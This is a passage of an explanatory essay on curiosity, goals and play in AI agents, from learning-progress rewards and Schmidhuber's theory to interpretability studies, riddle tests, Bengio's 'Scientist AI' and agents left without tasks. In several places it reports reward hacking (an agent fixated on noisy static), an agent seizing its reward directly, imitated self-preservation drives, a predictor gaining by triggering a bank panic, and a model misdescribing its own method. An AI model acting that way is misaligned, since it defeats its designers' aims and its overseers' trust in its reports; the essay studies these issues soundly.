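Curious agents score well partly because of how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues point out that designers are good at putting interesting things along the route they want players to take. In games where surprising events don't coincide with scoring points, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random.

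A television showing random static is a more basic problem. The agent cannot learn to predict the static, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps being rewarded for watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated a version of it in a maze where the agent could change what was on the screen, and so could keep earning rewards without making progress through the maze.

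### Paying for learning

The first proposed cure, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward errors that shrink over time. Researchers call this learning progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the formula

reward = log(expected error before the last update) − log(error now)

where an update is a round of training for the agent's predictive model. Imagine an agent in a room with a blank wall, a television showing static and an unfamiliar lock. With natural logarithms, the two kinds of reward might be as follows:

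| What the agent observes | Error before | Error now | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Static | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lock | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

An agent rewarded for surprise watches the static, while one rewarded for progress works on the lock. If the second agent's error on the lock next falls only from 1 to 0.9, its reward drops to about 0.11, and it will soon get more reward from working on something else.

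Static can still look like progress for a moment, because a model will sometimes predict it well by luck. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the error the old model would typically have made, and compare the current error with that estimate. They took the idea from neuroscience research that found people also track how fast they are learning when they choose what to explore.

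The choice of signal can make a large difference. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several signals in a grid of 900 squares, half of which showed a new random pattern on every visit. It measured how well each agent's model ended up predicting the orderly half. The average error was 7.11 with one signal that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, and 2.94 with another he published that year. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random half, so the agent using the first signal predicted the orderly squares no better than a perfect model would predict the random ones.

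### Schmidhuber's theory of interest

Schmidhuber has built a general theory on the idea of progress. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), an agent stores what it observes and tries to compress the record, meaning to describe it with fewer bits. Finding a regularity shortens the description, and the agent's reward is the saving:

reward = bits needed before − bits needed after

The mathematician's number play shows how this works. She could write down the sum of each of the 90 two-digit numbers and its reverse, which would take 720 bits at eight bits per sum. Then she notices that 57 + 75 = 132 is 11 × 12 and 58 + 85 = 143 is 11 × 13, where 12 and 13 are the sums of each number's digits. The answer is always 11 times the sum of the digits. If writing down this rule takes 100 bits, she has saved 620. The next sum, 64 + 46 = 110, saves her nothing more because the rule already covers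 it. She could not have shortened a record of 720 coin tosses this way, because it contains no rule to find.

Schmidhuber applies the same idea to science. Einstein's general relativity explained observations that departed from Newton's predictions, so it shortened the description of the world. The 2008 paper extends the principle to beauty, art, music and jokes. No general method can find the shortest description of a set of data, so the reward depends on which regularities a particular agent can find. One listener may therefore hear a pattern in music that another hears as noise.

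This account is persuasive about why people enjoy finding things out, but it explains less well why they enjoy what they already know. Someone who plays a favourite record for the hundredth time has little left to discover in it, and Aristotle thought contemplating what one knows was more pleasant than inquiring. Schmidhuber's agent would get no reward for going back over a finished proof unless it found something new there.

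### Machines that set their own goals

Some curious agents look for a certain sort of experience without choosing a particular task, such as opening a lock. Colas and colleagues, in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), survey agents that choose their own goals. Such an agent picks a goal and tries to reach it. A function scores how close it came, and the agent learns from the score and picks again. The engineer supplies no reward for any particular task.

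How an agent represents its goals determines what it can attempt. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Oudeyer (2022) recommend representing them in ordinary language, because it can express abstract goals and combine familiar words to form new goals. An agent that has learned to put the apple in the cupboard and to open the fridge can set itself the goal of putting the apple in the fridge. Teodorescu and Oudeyer expect such agents to progress from easy goals to hard ones until they have mastered every skill they can learn.

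An agent can use learning progress to choose among the goals. Suppose that over its last 100 attempts at each goal, its success rate stayed at 98 per cent for opening the fridge, rose from 20 to 45 per cent for cooking an egg, and stayed at zero for flying. It should practise cooking eggs, since it has nearly mastered opening the fridge and is making no progress at flying.

A language model could supply an endless list of such goals. It picks its words partly at random, so if someone asks it 100 times what to try in a kitchen, it will probably suggest dozens of different things. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) distinguishes this variety from curiosity. It traces how researchers moved from rewarding "what surprises the agent" to rewarding "what the agent is coming to understand", and examines what a language model agent would need for its predictions to drive its exploration. A model that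 proposes juggling eggs shows some imagination, but it would show something closer to curiosity if it proposed this because it couldn't yet predict what would happen, tried it, and used the result to change its next proposal.

In the survey, "autotelic" describes an agent that generates its own goals and learning signals, which is different from acting for the activity's own sake. A freelance translator may set herself a target of 2,000 words a day purely to pay the rent, and a child may play a game for its own sake even though someone else made up the rules.

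### Is curiosity only another reward?

An obvious objection is that every one of these systems runs to maximize a number that an engineer chose. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber's ideal agent chooses the actions with the highest expected compression progress over the rest of its life. On this view, such a machine does not explore for its own sake, just as a chess program does not play for the love of chess.

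The objection shows that these machines are poor examples of cognition without a goal. But an activity done for its own sake can contain a goal, as the number play does. To show that the machines don't explore for its own sake, the objector also has to show that their exploring is a means to something else.

For the engineers it often is. Hou and colleagues describe the standard recipe as

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

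where β sets how much curiosity counts. They use it because a robot in a maze may earn nothing for the task until it reaches the exit, and curiosity gives it something to learn from in the meantime. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the agent in front of the static as "reward-hacking", meaning that it earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. If they had wanted only an agent that sought out surprises, they would have had nothing to complain about. This tells us the function of the agent's curiosity, which may differ from the agent's aim.

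In novelty search, it is hard to say what has the aim of finding novelty. The robots in the maze don't, since they never see the archive, and the one that reached (0, 6) would have gone there even if a hundred others had already been there. The program that scores and breeds the robots does respond to novelty. If anything is exploring, it is the search as a whole, which tries out different robots.

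A single agent that learns as it goes is a better candidate, and researchers could test it much as psychologists test rats. They could let the agent explore a building until it always heads first for a room full of strange locks. They could then keep it out of the room and train its predictive model on recordings of the locks until there is nothing left to learn there. An agent that uses its current model to estimate how much it will learn should now go somewhere else. An agent that has only stored a high value for the room will go back at least a few times, as some rats kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted. The first agent would have learning as its goal, in the sense used here, while the second would have a habit of going where there used to be something to learn.

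Another experiment would separate exploring from raising the curiosity score. Suppose a button in the corridor raises the score without showing the agent anything new. If the agent gave up the locks and pressed the button all day, it would have been exploring as a means to the score. It would be harder to describe the agent that way if it ignored the button even though it could predict what pressing it would do. The result would depend heavily on the training, and an agent that found the button early would probably end up pressing it. The television differs somewhat from the button because static really is unpredictable. An agent that watches it all day may be exploring for the sake of surprise, even though its designers had hoped for something else.

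Some people might fail this test too. Some mathematicians would take a pill that gave them the thrill of discovery without the discovery, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never cared about mathematics.

### Did evolution do the same to us?

A defender of curious machines can reply that nobody chooses their curiosity from scratch. Natural selection presumably favoured curious people because their discoveries were useful, much as engineers favour curious agents because those agents learn to play games. Burda and colleagues similarly describe babies as exploring without a goal and picking up skills they will need later. An outside source doesn't disqualify the machine's curiosity any more than it disqualifies the mathematician's delight in numbers.

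People seem to track their own learning progress, which also helps the defender, because the signal that guides a curious machine may then resemble one that guides us. But the resemblance is in what the signals measure, and the comparison fails in other respects.

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and curiosity was at most one of the things that helped them do so. It is therefore easy to distinguish the function of a mathematician's curiosity from her aim. An engineer, however, writes a formula for curiosity and rewards the agent for it directly. This makes the machine look more like something that explores for the sake of exploring, because its training favours only learning. But this reward is more like whatever brain signal makes discovery rewarding than like reproductive success, and people have such a signal too.

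The timing differs too. Natural selection shaped the mathematician's ancestors, but it doesn't correct her if she loses interest in numbers and takes up the cello. If a machine still in training neglected learning for something else, it would earn less reward, and the training would tend to push it back toward learning. This difference disappears if the engineer stops the training and leaves the machine running.

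She also has other things to care about. She can put down her pencil when a friend rings, or decide that she has spent too many afternoons on palindromes. An agent whose only reward is learning progress has nothing to weigh against it. Adding a second reward for a task doesn't change this much, because the engineer sets the balance between the two by choosing β. To bring the agent closer to her position, an engineer would have to let it judge how much its curiosity matters, which would raise the question of where it got the standard for that judgment.

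Her enjoyment is the hardest difference to assess. Doing something for its own sake means valuing it, and an agent whose score goes up does not obviously value anything, even if engineers call the score a reward. Perhaps valuing something is just being guided by the right kind of signal, in which case an agent that passed the test with the locks would have gone a long way towards valuing learning. If valuing also requires that something feels good, we can't learn from these experiments whether the agent values learning, because the formula for learning progress would produce the same behaviour whether or not learning felt good to the agent.

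## Do language models have goals, habits or thinking they cannot report?

The engineer who builds a curious agent chooses its reward, but this doesn't tell her what the agent is trying to do. Developers of language models face the same problem. They train a model first to predict text and then, usually, to earn reward, but what the training favours may not be what the model itself aims at. Some people overlook this difference when they conclude from the first stage that a model has no goals because it only predicts text, or from the second that its goal must be reward.

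Good prediction can require working out what somebody is trying to do. Predicting the next move in the record of a game between two chess masters means looking for a strong move. A model that learned to do this would be working out how to win, even though its training scored only its predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suspect that models can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating human writing. Once developers have trained a model on reward, its output is no longer simply a prediction of what a person would have written.

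Knowing what an agent was rewarded for doesn't reliably reveal its goal either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent playing a video game earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. The paper concludes that the agent had learned the goal of reaching the end of the level. But the agent might have been seeking the reward and wrongly expected to get it there, or it might have learned only to run right. A wall that forced it to go left first would show whether it was only running right. It would be harder to tell whether it was seeking the reward or the end of the level, because in both cases it would look for a way around the wall.

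The same paper argues that a capable enough agent would take the reward directly, as a grown bear might take the fish from its trainer's hand instead of doing the trick. Doing so would earn the most reward, but a particular agent may have a different goal.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can learn more by changing something inside a model while it runs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since it writes one token at a time, it could have waited until the last word to choose a rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team expected to find this.

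Instead, the model had candidates ready before it began the second line. The researchers had broken its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The researchers then altered the features and let the model go on writing:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit".
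- When they added "green", a feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.
- When they made this sort of change anywhere except at the line break, it had no effect on the last word.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. "Like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, disappeared when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line on the added word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method sometimes misses the plan.

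A few examples from one company's model might not be typical, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 openly available models, some of them very small. They changed each model's internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line to see how this affected the end of the second. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model normally ended the second with "sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", the second line ended in "a golden light", and the words before the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending.

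They also tested whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme. They removed the last word of the second line and asked each model to fill the gap, without giving it the first line. Every model supplied a word with the missing rhyme more often than expected by chance.

The planned word is a goal under the definition used here, because the line changes when the researchers change the word, but it is a small goal that lasts for one line. It is unclear whether the model was also aiming to rhyme. A poet who noticed her line heading for "green" would change it, but Claude finished the line. The researchers' intervention may have been too strong for any correction to show. Another test would be to force an awkward word such as "although" into the middle of the line and see whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

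### Finding the way through a grid

Language model agents are supposed to pursue goals over many steps. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

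On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the agent's steps were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in grids without walls, but only two in three of its steps were best in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no reliable difference to its performance, so it wasn't simply inclined to go right or to head for one corner.

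The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

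When an agent makes a wrong move, its behaviour alone can't show whether it has stopped pursuing its goal or misread the map. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a second program to reconstruct the map from the agent's internal activity. The program identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their actual positions. The agent's steps were the best available on this reconstructed map 82.5 per cent of the time. Among the steps that were wrong on the real map, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an imprecise internal map.

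This evidence is weaker than it seems. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong step will quite often be right for a slightly different map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's steps better than the reconstructed one did.

Another program predicted the agent's moves from its internal activity. Before the agent had written out any reasoning, the program got the next five moves exactly right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But the agent may not be using the information that the program reads. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. This intervention is much less precise than the one that replaced the word "rabbit" with "habit".

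The behavioural results are still good evidence of a goal. The agent took a detour when it needed a key and found its way when the goal moved. The agent can pursue this goal even though the prompt supplied it, as with a commissioned proof, but these experiments don't show what the model would do without instructions. They also concern one fairly small model, and philosophers can still dispute whether anyone can measure goals objectively.

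### The cowboy and his horse

The model's mistake with the useless key may come from habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. Language models make a similar mistake with altered riddles.

An old riddle asks how a cowboy could arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the dates make sense without the horse. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave 100 adults six riddles each.

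| Who answered | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91 per cent of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. Memorisation seems partly responsible. The researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of a real riddle and asked it to continue. The better the models could recite a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the more often they got the altered version wrong.

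Other studies found similar results. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved nearly all the originals but often gave the original solution to variants where it was wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant should then switch to the remaining door. When the researchers altered the problem so that switching was the wrong choice, several models still recommended it.

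Nobody seems to have published a test like this on the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without the extended reasoning that many people now use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than the other eight at noticing when a riddle had no trick.

The closest evidence about newer models comes from a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning problems, some of them trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent and, by late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent in September 2026, above the human average. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol solved about 75 per cent of a pilot set of ordinary puzzles written by people, and Claude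 Opus 5.5 about 66 per cent. The newest models therefore probably fall for fewer altered riddles, but these scores don't show how many they still fall for.

### Is that a habit?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets that make it ill is working for something it no longer wants. In the riddles, by contrast, a correct answer is worth as much as ever, and only the old response is now wrong. A model that brings up the horse is more like the volunteers who, when rushed, tried to contact an organisation by the old method. Writing out its reasoning may help a model, much as extra time helped the volunteers. In the study with the Monty Hall problem, models that didn't reason step by step did worst on reworded versions of classic problems.

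The old answer might even serve a goal. People often misquote riddles, and a helpful listener answers the riddle they meant. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. If it still brought up the horse, correcting for a misquotation would be a poor explanation of its answer.

In a related test, models sometimes noticed the problem and carried on anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Across 1,145 such traps, the best of 12 models avoided only 54.8 per cent, though the researchers had kept the questions that models tended to fail. One model, GLM-5.1, went along with 86 per cent of the traps it explicitly noticed. This looks more like habit, because the model had already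 identified a reason to stop, but it may also have been deferring to the user.

To get closer to the rat experiment, a researcher has to change what success brings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does this with seven models. Each model gets the same writing task twice, with a different consequence for success each time, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who can't see the consequence then compare the two pieces. The study reports a gap between which outcomes the models prefer and how well they write to achieve them. The gap needn't reflect habit either. A conscientious translator may do her best whichever charity gets the fee, because she wants the translation to be good.

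*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze in which experimenters would give a model feedback through its internal activity instead of in words. They would push that activity in a "good" direction when the model stepped on gold and a "bad" direction when it stepped on mould, and later reverse the two. A model that learned from these signals should then start to seek out the mould. But a system with only stored values would also switch after enough reversed signals in the maze. To test for habit, the experimenters would have to make gold bad outside the maze and then see whether the model still went for it inside.

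### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's planned rhyme doesn't appear in the text until the end of the line, so a reader can't see the plan while Claude is writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues found another hidden process in how the same model adds. Given 36 + 59, it estimated the size of the answer and, in parallel, worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. It combined the two results to get 95.

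When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They found no sign that it had used this method. They think it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate those that people write, but people's writing couldn't show it how to add inside a neural network.

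The hidden process is flexible. The features that handle a 6 and a 9 were also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding two nines, the model gave the year as 1998.

Calling this processing "subconscious" is harmless if the word only means that the processing affects the answer and that the model's own account leaves it out or gets it wrong. But we normally use the word for people, who are conscious of other things, so using it for a model suggests that the model's written reasoning is conscious. The experiment provides no evidence about whether it is. Anthropic writes that Claude seems "unaware" of its methods, which could cause the same misunderstanding.

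The word also shouldn't suggest that the model is hiding something. A wrong explanation is a lie only if the speaker has access to the right one, and these researchers found that the model could add without being able to describe accurately how it did so. People are often in a similar position. The mathematician might say that she carried the 1 when she had just recognised the answer.

Like the search for an actor's name, this process is directed at a goal even though nobody can observe it by introspection. The routes produce the sum of the numbers in the question, and would produce a different sum if those numbers changed. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so there may be other hidden processes that look quite different.

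### An AI that only explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions about the world without having goals of its own. They think an AI far more capable than people would be safest if it were not an agent at all. Most developers, by contrast, are trying to make models better at pursuing goals. LawZero, a non-profit that develops the Scientist AI idea, holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome over another.

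Bengio and colleagues have since described the core of the system, a predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true. They want to keep it from imitating people. An ordinary language model trained on sentences like "I must not be switched off" learns to produce them. The predictor's training data would instead record that a particular person wrote the sentence, and the predictor would have to explain why.

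They also want training to ignore what happens after anyone uses a prediction. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 99 per cent, savers panic and the bank fails 99 times in 100. If it publishes 20 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails 20 times in 100. Both forecasts are honest, but they don't have the same expected squared error:

- Publishing 99 per cent: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
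- Publishing 20 per cent: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

A system rewarded for how accurate its predictions proved after publication would get more reward by starting the panic. Bengio and colleagues propose a "disinterested" predictor, trained only on a fixed set of records so that changing the world can't increase a prediction's reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward. The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or people who misuse the answers. The paper also specifies what the system that labels the records must do, but doesn't provide such a system.

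If it worked, the predictor would be a strong candidate for intelligence without agency. It could predict which of two bridge designs is more likely to collapse without wanting either bridge to stand. It might still have a goal in the thin sense used here, since a standard of accuracy would guide its answers, but it would have no goal for how the world should be.

One objection is that a scientist has to choose what to investigate, which brings goals back. Bengio and colleagues could try to avoid this by having the system choose whichever experiment it expects to yield the most information. But whether a vaccine works is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit of information, while the exact weights of 1,000 pebbles may contain thousands. A system that only counted bits would weigh the pebbles. To test the vaccine instead, it would need a ranking of what is worth knowing,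 and most such rankings depend on what somebody wants.

Bengio and colleagues partly accept this. They put any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, into separate software that people can inspect, and use the predictor to block actions too likely to do harm. The goals would belong to the people who ask the questions or to the surrounding software. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions a related part of the plan, in which the predictor would screen what people ask of a more powerful AI agent. The paper argues that a filter weaker than the agent can't reliably catch every harmful request. If the filter has to be as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would still need the agent.

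The division of labour is also hard to maintain within a single question. Someone who asks whether a conjecture is true has chosen the topic, but the system still has to select which intermediate results to consider. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes these results and the predictor estimates their probability. The Explainer must prioritise some lines of inquiry over others, and its priorities would change with the question. That counts as having a goal under the definition used here, although the goal needn't include any preference about what people do with the answer.

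## Do AI systems play when they are given no task?

A predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues propose does nothing until somebody asks it a question. An agent can keep acting without a task, and a few researchers have left agents running this way to see what they do. Some of the results look a lot like play. Asking an agent whether it is playing wouldn't establish that it is, because a language model can write that it is having fun whether or not it is. Biologists, who can't ask animals, have worked out ways to recognise play from behaviour.

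### Bees that roll balls

In 2005 Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, set out five criteria for recognising play in any species. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues applied them to bumblebees in *Do bumble bees play?* (2022). In an earlier experiment, bumblebees had learned to roll a ball to get a reward. The researchers noticed that bees also rolled balls in the tunnel to their food, where rolling brought no reward and the bees had plenty of room to walk round the balls.

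For the new study, researchers let 45 bees into a box for three hours a day over 18 days. A clear path led through the box to sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor lay on the other. The bees rolled balls 910 times in all, and one bee rolled them 117 times.

| Burghardt's criterion | Evidence from the bees |
|---|---|
| The behaviour has no obvious immediate use | Rolling never brought food, and the males never tried to mate with a ball. The bees weren't tidying up either, since they rolled some balls towards the path |
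| It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself | Once they had rolled a ball, bees entered the side with loose balls 1,467 times and the side with fixed balls 952 times |
| It differs in form from useful behaviour | Bees don't rotate flowers, and they never bit the balls or put out their tongues to feed |
| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way | Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and followed different routes |
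| The animal is relaxed | The bees had plenty of food and showed no signs of alarm |

The researchers also tested whether rolling balls was a reward. Another 42 bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes yellow and sometimes blue, and only one colour ever came with balls. The bees then had to choose between a yellow and a blue chamber without seeing inside. They preferred yellow in general, but they were more likely to choose a colour if they had found balls in a chamber of that colour.

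This is good evidence that the bees liked something about rolling, at least in the sense that they came back for it. It is less clear that they were looking for balls when they chose a chamber. The colour may have gained a stored value, as the lever did for well-trained rats. An experimenter could test this by letting a bee roll balls until it lost interest and then offering it the two colours. A bee that had been choosing a chamber to find balls should no longer prefer either colour.

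Galpayage Dona and colleagues think the rolling itself was not goal-directed, because the bees didn't get faster at it with practice, as they do at handling flowers. But practice makes an animal faster only if speed helps with what it is doing. People who go for a stroll every evening don't get faster either, and they may still have a goal, such as walking round a lake.

The bees' play is not much evidence of intelligence, because an animal can meet all five criteria for play without solving a problem or making a plan. The bees that learned to roll a ball for a reward are better evidence, but they were working for the reward rather than playing. So even if an AI agent plays, its play may not be intelligent.

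### Children who do things the hard way

Human play often involves more planning. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) give examples of children who decide to cross the dining room without touching the floor or to blow the peas off a plate. Suits thought that everyone who plays a game accepts unnecessary obstacles, and Chu and Schulz tested whether young children do this even in simple play.

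They first asked 24 children, mostly of preschool age, which of two characters was playing in each of three stories. In one story, both characters needed sticks for a campfire. One picked them up off the ground, while the other jumped for sticks on a tree. In another, both were taking a lift to the 14th floor, and one pressed a single button while the other pressed them all. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two. The inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, so these choices alone don't show that the children were judging efficiency.

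The next experiment tested how 38 four- and five-year-olds acted themselves. The experimenter asked each child to get a certain object, in one case to help her and in the other as a game. The researchers had deliberately made some objects hard to get, such as pencils on a wall just out of reach. The children acted efficiently when they were helping but put in unnecessary effort when they were playing. Chu and Schulz found the same contrast when children had to search for something.

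Suppose a child values getting a pencil at 5, and we subtract 1 for the effort of taking one from a table or 3 for the effort of jumping for one on the wall. The net value is 5 − 1 = 4 for the nearer pencil, on the table, and 5 − 3 = 2 for the one on the wall, so a child who is helping should take the nearer one. If she is playing and values the jumping itself at 4, the net value of jumping is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, which is more than the 4 she would get from taking the nearer pencil.

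The same child faces both requests, and only the request changes, which is evidence against the objection that the extra 4 is made up afterwards, like the doodler's utility function. Chu and Schulz also made a testable prediction, that children would be efficient at whatever hard thing they had chosen to do. A child who has decided to hop to the box, for example, should still take a sensible route.

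This helps us avoid mistaking play for incompetence when we judge intelligence. A child who jumps for a pencil on the wall has noticed the one that is easier to reach. In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu connects the great variety of goals in human play with people's ability to reason and plan in unfamiliar situations, which she calls a hallmark of intelligence. A child who wants to cross the room without touching the floor has to work out whether she can reach the sofa from the chair. Her planning seems as intelligent as it would be if she had a practical reason to avoid the floor, such as its being wet.

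### Models that can do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told language model agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents had no objects to play with, but each had a memory it could write to and could message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Whenever an agent finished a response, the software restarted it with a record of everything it had written, and Szeider counted each round as a cycle.

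Szeider ran six models released in 2025, three times each, for ten cycles. The 18 runs fell into three groups:

| What the agent mainly did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Built projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Studied its own workings | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

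One of the o3 agents took up the topic of ant colonies. Some computer programs find good routes by imitating the scent trails that ants lay, and the agent proposed adding a scent that warns others away. It wrote a program to test this but could not run it, so it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four mistakes.

A Gemini agent tried to predict its own behaviour. It wrote that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. It concluded that it should predict only the kind of action it would take, not the specific action. One of the Claude Opus agents started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. It decided that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

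All this activity had goals. The o3 agent was trying to write a working program, or it would have had no reason to look for mistakes. But it is hard to say whether it was playing. Chu and Schulz mention dolphins that blow nets of bubbles to trap fish and may keep doing so when there are no fish. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model that builds things when nobody needs them may be doing something similar. Szeider suspects that GPT-5 and o3 built projects because their training gave them a strong bias towards finishing tasks.

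The prompt described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored something was following instructions. Szeider also set most of the models to generate text with little randomness, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 with none. Three runs of the same model might agree because the model kept producing its most likely output, although Grok 4 did something different each time.

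A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported a more uniform result in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes its tests of the two models. Its researchers let two copies of a model talk to each other and told them little except that they were free. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then began to thank each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to spiritual themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tended to reach from different starting points.

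These conversations don't fit Burghardt's criteria well. Most of them ended in much the same way, whereas the bees rolled their balls differently each time. They could have ended that way without either copy trying to get there, because each copy responds to the other and a slight tendency can grow. If every message were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first (1.1^29 ≈ 16).

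This is a better candidate for undirected thinking than the o3 agent's project, though a wandering mind usually moves between more topics. It may also be partly a habit, since Anthropic found that about 13 per cent of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns even in tests where a model had a particular task or role.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more to do. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to a body on a simulated island. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agent received every object's position, size and colour as text rather than images, and replied with commands to move, stop, jump, pick up, place or throw. The researchers didn't tell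 the agents that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes.

Thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 and all named Eko, each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of what it had done and a separate file of what it had learned.

The agents' instructions contained no task. Each session began with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message telling it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

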